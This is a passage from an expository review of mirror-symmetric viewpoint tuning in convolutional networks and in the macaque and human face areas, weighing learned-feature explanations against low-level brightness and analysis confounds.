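In the untrained AlexNet, the index stayed roughly constant from layer to layer, so the jump depends on training. The index also peaked at a fully connected or average-pooling layer in every other convolutional network in the study, including VGG16, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt. A vision transformer did not show this pattern.

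### Equivariant maps, then pooling

The explanation is that training makes the feature maps approximately reflection-equivariant, and the next layer then combines activity from the whole map, so position no longer matters. If the maps are exactly equivariant and the object is symmetric, averaging each map gives the same response to a view and its mirror view.

This kind of equivariance is demanding because mirroring the picture may only move activity within each map, so the same map must respond to noses pointing left and right. A network could instead have a separate map for each direction, but mirroring would then swap the activity of the two maps, and their averages would still distinguish left from right.

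Equivariance can also grow over several layers without raising the index. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that a symmetry of the images preserves all similarities between feature vectors exactly when it acts on those vectors as an orthogonal transformation, such as a rotation. Rearranging the positions in a map is an orthogonal transformation, so in an equivariant layer the distance between two views equals the distance between their mirror views. The same equality holds in the view-tuned RDM above, which scores −0.6. Only pooling makes each view similar to its own mirror view, which explains why the index jumps instead of rising gradually.

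To test the explanation, Farzmahdi and colleagues measured equivariance as the average correlation between f(g(x)) and g(f(x)), where f computes a layer's feature maps and g mirrors a picture or a map. In the trained AlexNet, equivariance to left-right mirroring increased through the convolutional layers. It was weaker for upside-down mirroring and weakest for rotation by 90 degrees. The increase was just as clear for ordinary photographs. The untrained network had higher equivariance than the trained one in the first layer, where random filters have no strong orientation, but lower equivariance in deeper layers. The advantage of left-right over upside-down mirroring was also smaller without training. This makes sense if the network learned that advantage from photographs, since they usually still look natural when mirrored left to right but not when flipped upside down.

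A test of pooling replaced the first fully connected layer with a plain average of each map in the last convolutional stage. The index for the 225 objects was very similar, so the jump does not require any particular pattern of learned weights in that layer. Training made the actual layer's incoming weights much more symmetric between left and right, so it seems to do something comparable to averaging.

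### The same pictures with different labels

Farzmahdi and colleagues then trained four small networks with the same architecture, apart from the number of outputs, on different data. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, which are nearly all symmetric. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and most digits are asymmetric. They also made two variants of SVHN by mirroring half of its pictures:

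| Training set | Labels | Mirror-symmetric tuning for faces |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 kinds of animal and vehicle | Considerable |
| SVHN | 10 digits | Very low |
| symSVHN | 10 digits; a mirrored 7 counts as a 7 | Considerable |
| asymSVHN | 20 categories; a mirrored 7 has its own label | Low |

The comparison between symSVHN and asymSVHN is the strongest evidence that learning matters. Both networks trained on the same pictures with the same procedure, and Farzmahdi and colleagues tested them on the same faces. The networks differed only in their labels and in the ten extra outputs that the additional labels require. The pictures alone can't explain the difference in results, because any imbalance in brightness or contrast was present for both networks.

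Insensitivity to mirroring is somewhat expected in a network whose task rewards it. It is more surprising that the insensitivity carried over from house numbers to faces, which the network had never seen. The result also suggests that the effect does not require symmetric objects, since the tuning appeared for asymmetric digits such as 7 once their mirrored and ordinary versions shared a label. Many image classifiers are trained on randomly mirrored copies of their images, which also rewards insensitivity to mirroring. The CIFAR-10 network was trained without such copies, so ordinary photographs of symmetric categories can be enough to produce the tuning.

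One limitation is that there was only one network for each training set, and separate training runs can differ considerably, as Chen and colleagues found with their four copies of DINOv2-B. Another is that an effect of learning doesn't establish that the learned features are high-level. Training on symSVHN could have made a network respond to simpler properties that mirroring leaves unchanged, such as the total horizontal or vertical edge energy.

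### Which parts of the picture matter

Farzmahdi and colleagues next asked whether the tuning depends on the overall shape of an object or only on its local features. They greyed out random parts of each picture, 5,000 times per picture, and recorded a unit's response each time. Averaging the masks, weighted by the response, gave a map of the pixels that mattered most to the unit. They then compared three altered versions of the picture:

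- one that kept only the most important 25% of the object's pixels
- one that greyed out those pixels and kept the rest
- one that kept the important pixels but moved connected pieces of them to random places

For each of the 225 objects, they chose a unit with strongly symmetric tuning in the first fully connected layer and selected the pixels with the greatest effect on that unit. Keeping only these pixels largely preserved the tuning, and removing them abolished it. This is close to what we would expect, given how they selected the pixels.

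The shuffled pictures are more informative. For each object, Farzmahdi and colleagues took the most symmetric 5% of units, about 200, and calculated the index with and without shuffling. The two values agreed closely across objects. The units seem to respond to local features, such as a wheel or the profile of a nose, and to depend little on how these features fit together.

This counts against the idea that the tuning encodes the direction of the whole head. A unit that responds to the profile of a nose, wherever it is and whichever way it points, will distinguish profiles from front views without representing an angle. However, the experiment leaves open even simpler explanations. Moving pieces around on a uniform background hardly changes the image's mean luminance or contrast, so a unit that followed whole-image brightness would also keep its tuning after the pieces were shuffled.

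### Principal components of a turning head

An earlier explanation needs no labels at all. Leibo, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *View-tolerant face recognition and Hebbian learning imply mirror-symmetric neural tuning to head orientation*, derived mirror symmetry from Oja's rule, a simple model of how connections between neurons change with experience. A unit with weights w responds to a picture x with y = w·x, and then changes its weights by

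Δw = α(xy − y²w)

where α sets the speed of learning. The first term strengthens the weights of inputs that are active when the unit is active, and the second stops the weights from growing without limit. With enough pictures, w converges to their top principal component, the direction in which the pictures vary most. Variants of the rule let other units learn further components. All of them satisfy Cw = λw, where C is the covariance matrix of the pictures and λ is the variance along that component.

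Suppose that the unit sees a symmetric head turn from one profile to the other, and let R be the matrix that mirrors a picture. For every view x, the training pictures also include Rx, so mirroring them all leaves C unchanged and CR = RC. Mirror-symmetric tuning then follows:

1. C(Rw) = R(Cw) = λ(Rw), so the mirrored weights are also a principal component with the same λ.
2. If no other component has the same λ, then Rw must be either w or −w.
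3. The response to a mirrored view is w·(Rx) = (Rw)·x, which equals either w·x or −w·x.
4. Squaring the response removes the sign, so the unit responds equally to both views.

The squaring step is an assumption borrowed from energy models of visual neurons. The symmetry also depends on the learning rule. Leibo and colleagues found no mirror-symmetric tuning in a simulation that used independent component analysis, which finds a different set of directions in the same pictures.

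The proof does not require high-level features, and Leibo and colleagues obtained mirror-symmetric tuning curves from a model that received raw pixels. Such tuning, even when learned, is therefore weak evidence of a sophisticated code for viewpoint.

The model also matches the macaque face patches less well when faces are off-centre. R mirrors a picture around its vertical midline, so the symmetry holds only for centred faces. When Farzmahdi and colleagues rebuilt the model and moved the test faces 15 pixels both horizontally and vertically, the model's index dropped sharply, while AlexNet's hardly changed. Neurons in AL, the macaque face patch where mirror-symmetric tuning is common, also tolerate changes of position fairly well.

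A reviewer of Farzmahdi and colleagues' paper argued that Leibo and colleagues had implied in earlier work that mirror-symmetric tuning would extend to other symmetric objects. Farzmahdi and colleagues replied that the earlier model has to learn from each category separately, whereas their own networks showed the tuning for categories absent from training.

### Recovering the 3D face

Yildirim, Belledonne and colleagues (2020) proposed a more ambitious explanation in *Efficient inverse graphics in biological face processing*. They trained a network called EIG to infer from a picture of a face the 3D shape, surface colouring, lighting and head pose that a graphics program would need to draw it. The main part of EIG is an adapted AlexNet.

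Yildirim and colleagues then compared EIG's layers with Freiwald and Tsao's recordings from the face patches. For each layer and patch, they fitted the similarities between pictures as a weighted sum of three templates, one for each viewpoint code. Over three successive stages, the weights for EIG correlated at 0.96 with those for the patches. For a VGG network trained to recognise people, the correlation was 0.36, and no layer resembled the AL patch. They concluded that the face patches recover the 3D properties of a face rather than merely extracting features for identifying people.

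Farzmahdi and colleagues found that networks trained to classify objects also developed an AL-like layer, which weakens this conclusion. They suggest that the face-recognition network did badly because of its task and its training pictures, which were mainly frontal. Its features seem to preserve less information about viewpoint. In its first fully connected layer, the average correlation distance between views of the same face was 0.70, compared with 0.93 in VGG16, a similar network trained on a wide range of objects. The average distance between different faces in the same view was 0.84 in the face-recognition network and 0.58 in VGG16.

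Farzmahdi and colleagues also compared AlexNet with the same monkey recordings. Patch AL matched the first fully connected layer best, while the earlier patches ML and MF matched the last convolutional layers. To find out how much mirror symmetry contributed to these matches, they split the features into two parts:

f(x) = ½[f(x) + f(g(x))] + ½[f(x) − f(g(x))]

The first part, which stays the same when the picture is mirrored, accounted for nearly all of the match with AL. The second, which changes sign, contributed more to the match with ML and MF. This is good evidence that object classification can produce distances like those in AL, but not that the same features produce them in the monkey.

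EIG also shows that a layer with mirror-symmetric distances can still carry information about left and right. The network estimates head pose directly from its AL-like layer, so that layer must retain some difference between mirror views, even if the difference contributes little to the RDM. The same may be true of AlexNet, where a linear probe could well distinguish left from right despite an index above 0.6. Farzmahdi and colleagues did not report such a probe.

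### Mirror-symmetric units without training

A result from untrained networks seems to contradict the claim that the tuning depends on learning. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave AlexNet random weights and looked for units that responded more strongly to faces than to other objects. On average, they found about 250 such units among the 43,264 in the last convolutional layer. Some appeared to be view-invariant and others mirror-symmetric.

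Farzmahdi and colleagues reproduced the analysis with the original code but found that the criterion for mirror symmetry was too loose. It required a unit's response to peak at a profile or half-profile, but did not require a strong response to the opposite view. Averaging units that prefer the left profile with units that prefer the right one gives a symmetric curve, even if hardly any individual units are symmetric.

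Their stricter criterion requires the second-highest response to be to the mirror view of the preferred one, and the lowest to be to the front view. This left far fewer units:

| Units that pass | Full profile | Half-profile |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network, original criterion | 58 | 28 |
| Untrained network, stricter criterion | 3 | 1 |
| Trained network, stricter criterion | 5 | 9 |

Some units would probably pass by luck, because a unit whose responses ranked the five views at random would have a 1 in 30 chance of meeting these two conditions for full profiles, and the same chance for half-profiles. The effect of training was clearest in the first fully connected layer, where the share of all units that were mirror-symmetric more than doubled.

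Mirror-symmetric units exist without training, but training makes them more common and is needed for the jump in the index for faces. In the evaluation published with the paper by Farzmahdi and colleagues, the editors similarly credit learning with expanding the tuning, which is a weaker claim than saying that learning creates it. Architecture can evidently contribute to view invariance as well. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2022) reports that view-invariant units in untrained networks help a classifier detect objects from various viewpoints, even if the classifier learned from only one.

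### Transformers and other parts of the visual cortex

The vision transformer is the main exception to mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning among the networks that Farzmahdi and colleagues tested. This is compatible with their explanation, since a transformer has no convolutional feature maps for a later layer to pool. Ông and Bökman (2026) point out in *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* that standard vision transformers do not explicitly encode symmetries of the image plane, such as reflection, and they present a design that builds these symmetries in.

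However, a standard transformer could still learn approximate equivariance from its training images. Averaging its tokens would then be equivalent to pooling a feature map, and might produce mirror-symmetric tuning. Farzmahdi and colleagues don't report testing this, and they included only one transformer, a classifier trained on ImageNet, so we can infer little from their results about encoders such as DINOv2 and CLIP.

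*Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) later tested these encoders on a related task, without using the index. The task was to tell whether the second picture in a pair was a rotated version of the first or a mirrored one. Some pictures showed block shapes that cannot be rotated to match their mirror images. An exactly reflection-invariant layer could not solve this task, because every picture of the mirrored shape is also the mirror image of some view of the original.

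CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3 did better than transformers trained on labelled categories, and intermediate layers did better than final ones. The intermediate layers therefore retain information that distinguishes a shape from its mirror image. The decline in the final layers is consistent with partial reflection invariance, but these layers may also have lost other shape information that the task requires.

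Other researchers have divided the monkey inferior temporal cortex into four three-stage networks, one of which is the face patches. Farzmahdi and colleagues' explanation predicts that the middle stages of the other three networks will respond similarly to mirror views of symmetric objects, including kinds of object the monkey has never seen. They don't claim that mirror-symmetric tuning is a necessary step towards view invariance, as Freiwald and Tsao had suggested it might be, because some models go directly from view-tuned to view-invariant responses.

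Chairs and airplanes would test the prediction better than cars or boats. In AlexNet, cars and boats scored high from the first convolutional layer, so mirror-symmetric responses to them in the cortex could have the same low-level origin.

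## The low-level explanation of mirror symmetry and the replies

Experiments on people have produced conflicting results about mirror symmetry. The dispute is mainly about the fusiform face area (FFA), a region on the underside of the human brain that responds more to faces than to other objects. If the FFA contains neurons like those in the macaque patch AL, people and monkeys may share an intermediate stage of face processing. Researchers can rarely record from single neurons in people, so they use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). It measures blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in voxels that each contain a very large number of neurons.

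### Six experiments on the fusiform face area

Revsine and colleagues compared six fMRI experiments from five papers. All six found view-tuned responses in the FFA, and four of the five that tested for mirror symmetry there reported it. Mirror symmetry was less common in two other face areas, and no experiment found it in the early visual cortex.

The experiments' conclusions correspond fairly closely to their methods of analysis. Three of the four experiments that reported mirror symmetry recentered their data, which can turn a stronger response to front views into apparent mirror symmetry. The fourth did not recenter, but it used classifier accuracy, which depends on Euclidean distance, as one of its distance measures. The experiment that did not find mirror symmetry, published by Ramírez and colleagues in 2014, did not recenter either. It used both Euclidean and correlation distances,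 but based its conclusion on a comparison of explicit models of how neurons might be tuned.

Six experiments are too few to rule out coincidence, and they also differed in other ways, such as whether people had to keep their eyes still. A full explanation must account for why front views would evoke stronger responses, and why mirror symmetry appears in later areas but not in early ones.

Revsine and colleagues propose that view tuning and mirror symmetry both result from uneven brightness and contrast in the pictures, combined with the wiring of the brain. The early visual cortex in each hemisphere receives the opposite half of the visual field, while later areas increasingly combine both halves. In the two face databases, brightness and contrast mostly change linearly with head angle when measured over half of the picture, and follow a symmetric curve when measured over the whole picture.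 An area that responded only to brightness and contrast would therefore tend to look view-tuned if it received half of the picture, and could look mirror-symmetric if it received all of it.

### A network that only averages

To test this idea, Revsine and colleagues built a network with eight layers and two hemispheres. In the main version, it works as follows:

1. Each of the 4,096 units in layer 1 averages 16 randomly chosen pixels. For one hemisphere, the probability of choosing a pixel is proportional to r^(−0.83) / (1 + e^(−4x)), where r is the distance from the centre of the picture and x is the horizontal position, both in degrees of visual angle. The other hemisphere uses the mirror image of this formula.
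2. Each of the 1,024 units in every later layer averages 16 randomly chosen units from the layer before. Each of these inputs comes from the opposite hemisphere with probability p, which rises in steps of 0.08 from 0.02 (between layers 1 and 2) to 0.5 (between layers 7 and 8).
3. Each unit's activation is multiplied by a fixed random number between 0 and 1, because a scanner also picks up some voxels more strongly than others.

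The factor r^(−0.83) models *cortical magnification*, the extra space in the visual cortex for the centre of gaze. The other factor in step 1 changes steeply at the midline, so nearly all of a unit's pixels come from one half of the picture.

The halves then mix quickly. If a share s of a unit's input comes from the other half of the picture, the share in the next layer is s(1 − p) + (1 − s)p. Starting from roughly zero, this gives:

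| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input from the other half | 0% | 2% | 12% | 25% | 38% | 46% | 49% | 50% |

Averaging also makes the units more alike. A unit in layer 3 combines up to 16³ = 4,096 pixel samples, so in late layers every unit has nearly the same value, the average brightness of the picture with extra weight on the centre. After step 3, all views produce nearly the same pattern, which consists of the random sensitivities, and brighter views produce it more strongly. As in the earlier example, the views share a pattern g, and a small component v distinguishes left from right. The correlation distance doesn't depend on the strength of g, so it reflects the small differences that remain, while the Euclidean distance mostly reflects strength.

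Revsine and colleagues ran the network on both databases, once with pixel brightness as the input and once with Gabor energy. With plain correlation distances, the view-tuned model fitted better than the mirror-symmetric one in every layer except layer 1 for Gabor energy in one database. They attribute the mirror symmetry there to the spatial structure of the pictures. With Euclidean distances, the mirror-symmetric model fitted significantly better in the last two layers in all four combinations of database and input, and with recentered correlations it did so in two of the four. The results were broadly the same with 1 to 32 inputs per unit.

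No unit in this network was built or trained to detect viewpoint, so mirror symmetry in a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) does not require such units. This does not show that the FFA works the same way. The network leaves out feedback, learning and any selectivity for faces, and Revsine and colleagues describe it as a tool for understanding the analysis, not a realistic model of the visual system. They also assume that people look at the centre of the face, which only three of the six experiments required. To explain the results of two of the others, they have to assume that people moved their eyes systematically towards the facial features.

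### One set of scans, three analyses

The model predicts that the apparent code in the FFA should change with the distance measure, while the early visual cortex should look view-tuned on every measure. Revsine and colleagues checked this with scans of eight people who had viewed faces in five orientations. The table gives the average rank correlation between the brain RDMs and each model:

| Distance | Early visual cortex: view-tuned | Early visual cortex: mirror-symmetric | FFA: view-tuned | FFA: mirror-symmetric |
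|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.54 | −0.30 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Correlation, recentered | 0.60 | −0.21 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Euclidean | 0.47 | −0.27 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

Both predictions held. In the FFA, the view-tuned model fitted significantly better with plain correlation, and the mirror-symmetric model fitted significantly better with Euclidean distance. The recentered result is weaker, because the fit of 0.22 was only just significant in a one-tailed test and was not significantly higher than the view-tuned model's 0.11.

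The scans came from the 2014 experiment that had found no mirror symmetry, so they show that a different analysis of the same data could have supported the opposite conclusion. Reanalysing the experiments that did find it would be more informative. If their mirror symmetry disappeared with plain correlation distances, the choice of analysis would explain most of the disagreement. If it remained, that would be evidence against the low-level account.

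The scans also don't show that brightness is the cause. The explanation requires a stronger response to front views, but attention or some other internal process could produce that too. Revsine and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions for later areas would then be essentially the same. They measured brightness in the two databases but report no such measurements for the pictures these eight people saw. They call for new experiments to test whether mirror symmetry disappears when the imbalances are removed.

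I think there is good evidence that mirror symmetry in the FFA can be a difference in response strength, but much weaker evidence that low-level image properties cause that difference.

The right distance measure depends on the question. For inferring how neurons are tuned, Revsine and colleagues prefer measures based on angles, such as the correlation distance. They cite recordings from the macaque face patches in which the angles between response patterns carried nearly all the information about identity and head orientation, and their lengths carried almost none. They recommend against recentering because it mixes angle and length.

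Even the fit of 0.00 is weak evidence about individual neurons. If mirror-symmetric neurons were spread evenly through the FFA, every voxel would contain a similar mixture, and the pattern across voxels might not reveal them. Revsine and colleagues therefore leave open whether people have such neurons. They add that the experiments reporting mirror symmetry could not detect information about identity, whereas many AL neurons distinguish between people.

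### Patterns that carry over between people

More evidence for mirror symmetry in the human brain came from comparisons between people. In 2019, Flack and colleagues warped the scans to a common anatomical template, averaged the voxel patterns of all but one person, and correlated the averages with the remaining person's patterns. They concluded that the FFA contains a mirror-symmetric code.

Ramírez, Revsine and Merriam (2020) object in *What do across-subject analyses really tell us about neural coding?* that this method mostly detects overall response strength. They simulated each person as a two-layer network with its own random connections, so a unit in one network has no counterpart in another and the detailed patterns can't carry over. The networks shared only a fixed pattern of measurement sensitivity and the overall strength of the response to each view.

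The inputs had a view-tuned structure by design. When all views had the same strength, the comparison between networks found no shared structure. When strength varied symmetrically around the front view and the data were recentered, the comparison wrongly favoured the mirror-symmetric model, whether the front view was the strongest or the weakest. When strength followed a straight-line trend, the comparison favoured the view-tuned model. The result therefore depended on strength, even when it was correct.

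Ramírez and colleagues then examined the face pictures printed in the 2019 paper. Front views had the highest luminance and the lowest contrast, and varied least from person to person. The researchers repeatedly averaged neighbouring pixels to imitate the coarse grain of a brain scan, then compared the resulting pictures. When they used correlation distances, the comparisons showed mirror symmetry only at the coarsest grain and only after recentering.

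This is a serious objection to the 2019 conclusion because the simulations reproduce the main pattern behind it without any mirror-symmetric code, though they don't show that the FFA lacks such a code. The objection is weaker for artificial networks, where an experimenter can compare views within a single network and identify each unit exactly.

### Equalised pictures

Revsine and colleagues suggest that the same biases matter for interpreting mirror symmetry in artificial networks, including in the work of Farzmahdi and colleagues, who reply that they had removed the suspected cause. They used SHINE, a software toolbox for controlling low-level image properties, to give the objects the same mean luminance and contrast in every picture.

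This rules out the simplest version of the low-level account, but the pictures can still differ in relevant ways. SHINE equalised only the object's pixels, and the object's area can change with viewpoint. If an object covers a share A of the picture, and its pixels have variance σ² and the same mean as the grey background, the variance of the whole picture is Aσ². If a head covers 30% of the picture in profile and 25% from the front, the profile has 20% more whole-picture variance, although the contrast within the head is identical. Left and right profiles cover about the same area, so this imbalance is mirror-symmetric.

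In the conference abstract *Understanding visual symmetry-related responses in brains and machines*, Ramirez, Katti and Bandettini (2025) report that the pictures used by Farzmahdi and colleagues still contain confounds like those in the human studies. They also argue that equalising the pictures' spectra (the energy at each spatial frequency and orientation) fails as a control when the system gives more weight to the centre. The primate visual cortex does this through cortical magnification, and they report a similar bias in pretrained networks.

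Farzmahdi and colleagues describe equalising luminance and contrast, not spectra, but the argument about the centre applies to these as well. Take two pictures, each with a centre and a surround of equal area:

| | Centre | Surround | Plain average | Average with 70% weight on the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front view | 120 | 80 | 100 | 108 |
| Profile | 80 | 120 | 100 | 92 |

The pictures have the same average brightness, but their averages differ when the centre is weighted more heavily. Such weighting can have a large effect, as it does in the network of Revsine and colleagues. Pixel contrast across whole pictures was lowest for front views, but the corresponding measure in layer 1, where units sample the centre more heavily, was highest for them.

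The abstract weakens the claim that equalisation removed all low-level confounds, but it doesn't say how large the remaining ones are, so it doesn't show that they could produce the high mirror-symmetry index in AlexNet. Ramirez and colleagues propose manipulating the low-level variation instead of trying to eliminate it, then comparing how well rival models predict the responses to new data.

### Recentering over 2,025 pictures

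The reply also addresses the distance measure. In their main analysis, Farzmahdi and colleagues standardised each unit over all 2,025 pictures. This includes recentering, so one might suspect the same artefact as in the brain scans.

The risk is smaller here, for a reason that neither paper works out. In an experiment that shows only heads, the mean response necessarily lies between the weakest and the strongest responses to heads. In a set with nine categories of object, it need not. Suppose again that the profiles evoke g + 0.1v and g − 0.1v, and the front view evokes 2g:

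| Mean that is subtracted | Correlation between the profiles | Correlation between left profile and front | Apparent code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5g | 0.92 | 0.98 | View-tuned |
| 1.5g | 0.92 | −0.98 | Mirror-symmetric |

In this example, false mirror symmetry appears only if the mean response to the whole picture set falls between the response to the profiles and the response to the front view. We can't tell from the method alone whether that happened in AlexNet.

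However, Farzmahdi and colleagues found a similar pattern in AlexNet using unstandardised activations and plain correlation distances, so recentering can't cause the jump in mirror symmetry at AlexNet's first fully connected layer.

They report no such test for the four small networks they trained on photographs and house numbers, so the comparison between labelling schemes rests on standardised activations. The difference between the networks would still be an effect of training, but it could be partly a difference in how strongly they respond to front views, which would be less interesting than a change in the pattern of features. Repeating the analysis without standardisation would settle this and requires no new training.

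Plain correlation distances also do not exclude every effect of brightness. They ignore a change that multiplies all activations by the same factor, but brightness can affect some units and not others. For example, a layer might have one unit that always outputs 1, one that outputs the brightness of the picture, and one that always outputs 0. If both profiles have a brightness of 1 and the front view has a brightness of 2, the profiles evoke (1, 1, 0) and the front view evokes (1, 2, 0). The correlation is 1 between the profiles and 0.87 between either profile and the front view. The layer is therefore perfectly mirror-symmetric without recentering, even though it encodes only brightness.

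The two controls are therefore more convincing together than separately. Equalisation reduces the differences in brightness, and the plain correlation distance removes much of the effect of any remaining differences. An image-computable model with centre-weighted brightness, contrast and object area would show how much is left.

### Pooling brightness or pooling features

The two explanations rely on a similar mechanism. A map of pixel brightness is reflection-equivariant, since mirroring the photograph mirrors the map, and its average stays the same. The late layers in the model of Revsine and colleagues are thus a special case of the mechanism that Farzmahdi and colleagues describe, with brightness or edge energy in place of learned features. The remaining dispute is over which features are pooled. Farzmahdi and colleagues suggest that connections between the hemispheres could do in the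 brain what pooling does in a convolutional network.

The untrained AlexNet saw the same pictures, and its index did not jump at the first fully connected layer. This does not settle the question in favour of learned features, because the two models are random in different ways. Revsine and colleagues chose connections at random but gave them all equal weight, so each unit computes an average. An untrained AlexNet has random weights centred on zero, so some are positive and some negative. A unit that adds the left side of a map and subtracts the right side will respond differently to a mirrored picture, even if the map shows only brightness.

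A fairer test would average each feature map of the untrained network. Farzmahdi and colleagues found that doing this in the trained network was enough to produce the jump. If the untrained network also showed the jump, the pictures and pooling would be enough to explain it. If it didn't, the case for learned features would be much stronger.

### Labels and single neurons

The experiment in which Farzmahdi and colleagues changed only the labels is harder to explain with the low-level account. Both networks received the same face pictures, but only the one trained to treat mirrored digits alike showed considerable mirror symmetry.

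A weaker version of the account could still be true, because a network can learn to ignore mirroring without learning high-level features. The tuning that remains might depend on the profile of a nose or on centre-weighted brightness. Testing the two networks on heads under varied lighting would help distinguish these possibilities, because tuning based on brightness should change with the lighting.

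Mirror symmetry in single-neuron recordings is also hard to explain by the choice of analysis. Freiwald and Tsao directly compared each AL cell's responses to different views, so the tuning they found does not depend on recentering the data or measuring distances between patterns. Low-level biases are still possible in principle. Revsine and colleagues note that the pictures the monkeys saw had similar imbalances and that luminance and contrast influence cells in the middle face patches, but they think these imbalances are unlikely to explain the mirror-symmetric responses to identity in AL.

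The direction of the effect partly supports them. The FFA results depend on stronger responses to front views, which are also the brightest in the face databases. Many AL cells instead responded much more strongly to a profile than to front views. Higher contrast in profiles could contribute to this preference, but it would have to account for a large difference in firing.

A cell that prefers the same people in both profiles could still be following brightness, because someone with dark hair has dark hair from either side. Recording from AL while varying the lighting and hair colour of the same heads could separate the two explanations. A cell that follows brightness should change which people and views it prefers, while a cell tuned to the structure of the face should largely keep its preferences.

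## When a low-level explanation counts against a high-level representation

In the dispute over mirror symmetry, one group finds a pattern that looks like a code for viewpoint, and another group produces a similar pattern from brightness. The second result does not by itself show that the network lacks a code for viewpoint. If an explanation in terms of the image were enough to rule out a representation, no vision network could represent anything, because every vision network computes its activations from pixels. For any layer, the layers before it are a function of the pixels that completely explains its activations.

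A low-level explanation counts against a high-level representation when it is *generic*, meaning that a model with nothing specific to viewpoint produces the same pattern from the same pictures. The averaging network of Revsine and colleagues is an example. If such a model succeeds, the pattern would probably have appeared whether or not the layer represents viewpoint.

A generic explanation for a result removes support for the claim that a layer represents viewpoint, but it doesn't refute the claim. Suppose we give even odds to a layer having a viewpoint code, and such a code would produce mirror-symmetric distances 90% of the time. If a layer without the code would produce them only 10% of the time, finding them raises the probability of a code to 90%. If uneven brightness would produce them 80% of the time without a code, finding them raises the probability only to 53%. The probability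 doesn't fall in either case.

### How generic the model really is

A model can have generic features and still contain a viewpoint detector. An encoding model's Gabor features aren't specific to heads, but its weights are fitted to the layer's own responses. If the layer distinguishes left from right profiles, the fitted weights will tend to do so too. Revsine and colleagues avoided this problem by not fitting their network's connections to anything. A fitted model would be more convincing if the experimenter fitted it on pictures without heads, such as landscapes, and it then predicted the layer's response to each view of a head.

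If the generic model explains all the explainable variance on pictures where brightness and viewpoint vary independently, it leaves nothing for a viewpoint code to explain. The same score on ordinary pictures, where brightness closely follows head angle, would be much weaker evidence against a viewpoint code.

More often, the generic model and the viewpoint labels explain much of the same variance, and variance partitioning can't assign that shared variance to either one. The generic model may also fail on new images, as Ding's outline-and-shadow baseline did outside coverage, while the layer still follows viewpoint, but this failure is evidence against only that model.

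### Scrambled objects

Neuroscientists have had the same argument about object categories for much longer. The ventral visual pathway, which runs from the early visual cortex along the underside of the brain to the temporal lobe, responds with different patterns to faces, houses and chairs. The argument is about whether these patterns reflect the categories or the visual properties that members of a category share.

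In *Category-selective patterns of neural response in the ventral visual pathway*, Coggan, Liu and colleagues (2016) argued directly for an explanation based on visual properties. They took 180 greyscale pictures of bottles, chairs, faces, houses and shoes, and scrambled each in two ways. Any picture is a sum of striped patterns, each with a strength and a phase, which determines where the stripes fall. Global scrambling kept the strengths and randomised the phases across the whole picture. Local scrambling did this separately in each square of an 8 by 8 grid, so a rough outline of the object survived.

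Twenty-one people correctly named the objects in 98.4% of the intact pictures, 6.9% of the locally scrambled ones and 0.8% of the globally scrambled ones. Another 22 people viewed the pictures in a scanner, with the most scrambled first so that they didn't know which categories to expect. Coggan and colleagues measured how similar the voxel patterns were within and between categories, which gave 15 correlations for each kind of picture. The values for intact pictures correlated strongly with those for locally scrambled pictures (r = 0.88) and less strongly with those for globally scrambled ones (r = 0.53). Leaving out the early visual areas V1 to V4 hardly changed the results.

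Coggan and colleagues conclude that the pathway's organisation reflects tuning to basic image properties, but the properties that survive scrambling can't fully explain it. When they compared each person with the group, the match was 0.70 for local scrambling and 0.23 for global scrambling, both below the noise ceiling of 0.92 (all on a scale transformed for averaging correlations). By a rough calculation, that is about 70% of the explainable variance for local scrambling and 10% for global. Most of the resemblance therefore seems to depend on the outline and the rough position of light and dark, and very little on the overall energy at each orientation and spatial frequency.

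Ramírez and colleagues' objection to comparisons between people is relevant here, because Coggan and colleagues also recentered the voxel patterns and compared each person with the average of the others. The objection is probably less serious in this case because the average response strength differed only marginally between categories.

The main objection concerns the prediction. Coggan and colleagues assumed that a code for categories would give no correspondence between intact and scrambled pictures. Bracci, Ritchie and Op de Beeck (2017), in *On the partnership between neural representations of object categories and visual features*, point out that this is true only of an abstract code whose format doesn't depend on visual features. They distinguish two more plausible hypotheses:

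- A *diagnostic featural code* represents visual features that happen to indicate a category, such as roundness for faces.
- A *feature-based categorical code* represents the category itself, using visual features to do so.

The low-level explanation and the high-level one both predict that a scrambled face will evoke some of the response to a face, so finding this doesn't distinguish between them. Bracci and colleagues propose looking for a *residual category effect*, a difference between categories that remains after accounting for the visual features. I think this is the right test in principle, but it can only rule out the features that the experimenter thought of.

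Scrambling could help show which image statistics a layer uses to tell viewpoints apart. Local scrambling normally keeps the average brightness of each square, so a layer that relied on the brightness of the picture's left half would still tell left profiles from right ones. Global scrambling spreads light and dark randomly across the picture, so the same layer should fail. If a layer still separated the two profiles after global scrambling, it would have to rely on differences in oblique edges, because mirroring a picture leaves its total horizontal and vertical energy unchanged.

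### Texforms

In *Mid-level visual features underlie the high-level categorical organization of the ventral stream*, Long, Yu and Konkle (2018) kept more of each picture and reached a different kind of conclusion. They studied how the cortex is organized at a large scale by animacy and real-world size. According to *Principles of coarse-scale functional organization in occipitotemporal cortex*, earlier work had divided this organization into large objects, small objects, and animals of any size.

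Long and colleagues used a texture-synthesis algorithm to turn pictures of animals and objects into *texforms*. These keep local texture and coarse form, but *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space* explains that they lack clear contours and 3D shape. People can't tell what the original object was, but texforms still evoked the same large-scale organisation as the original pictures along the entire ventral pathway. Measures of curvature and the intermediate layers of a convolutional network both predicted the structure of the responses well.

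The finding that a substantial part of the organisation doesn't require recognition is compatible with two readings. It can be read as another deflationary result, since cortex that seemed to respond selectively to animals responds in much the same way to unrecognisable blobs. It also fits the view that the brain builds its distinction between animals and objects out of features such as curvature. Animals tend to be more curved than artefacts, so computing curvature is a sensible step towards recognising an animal.

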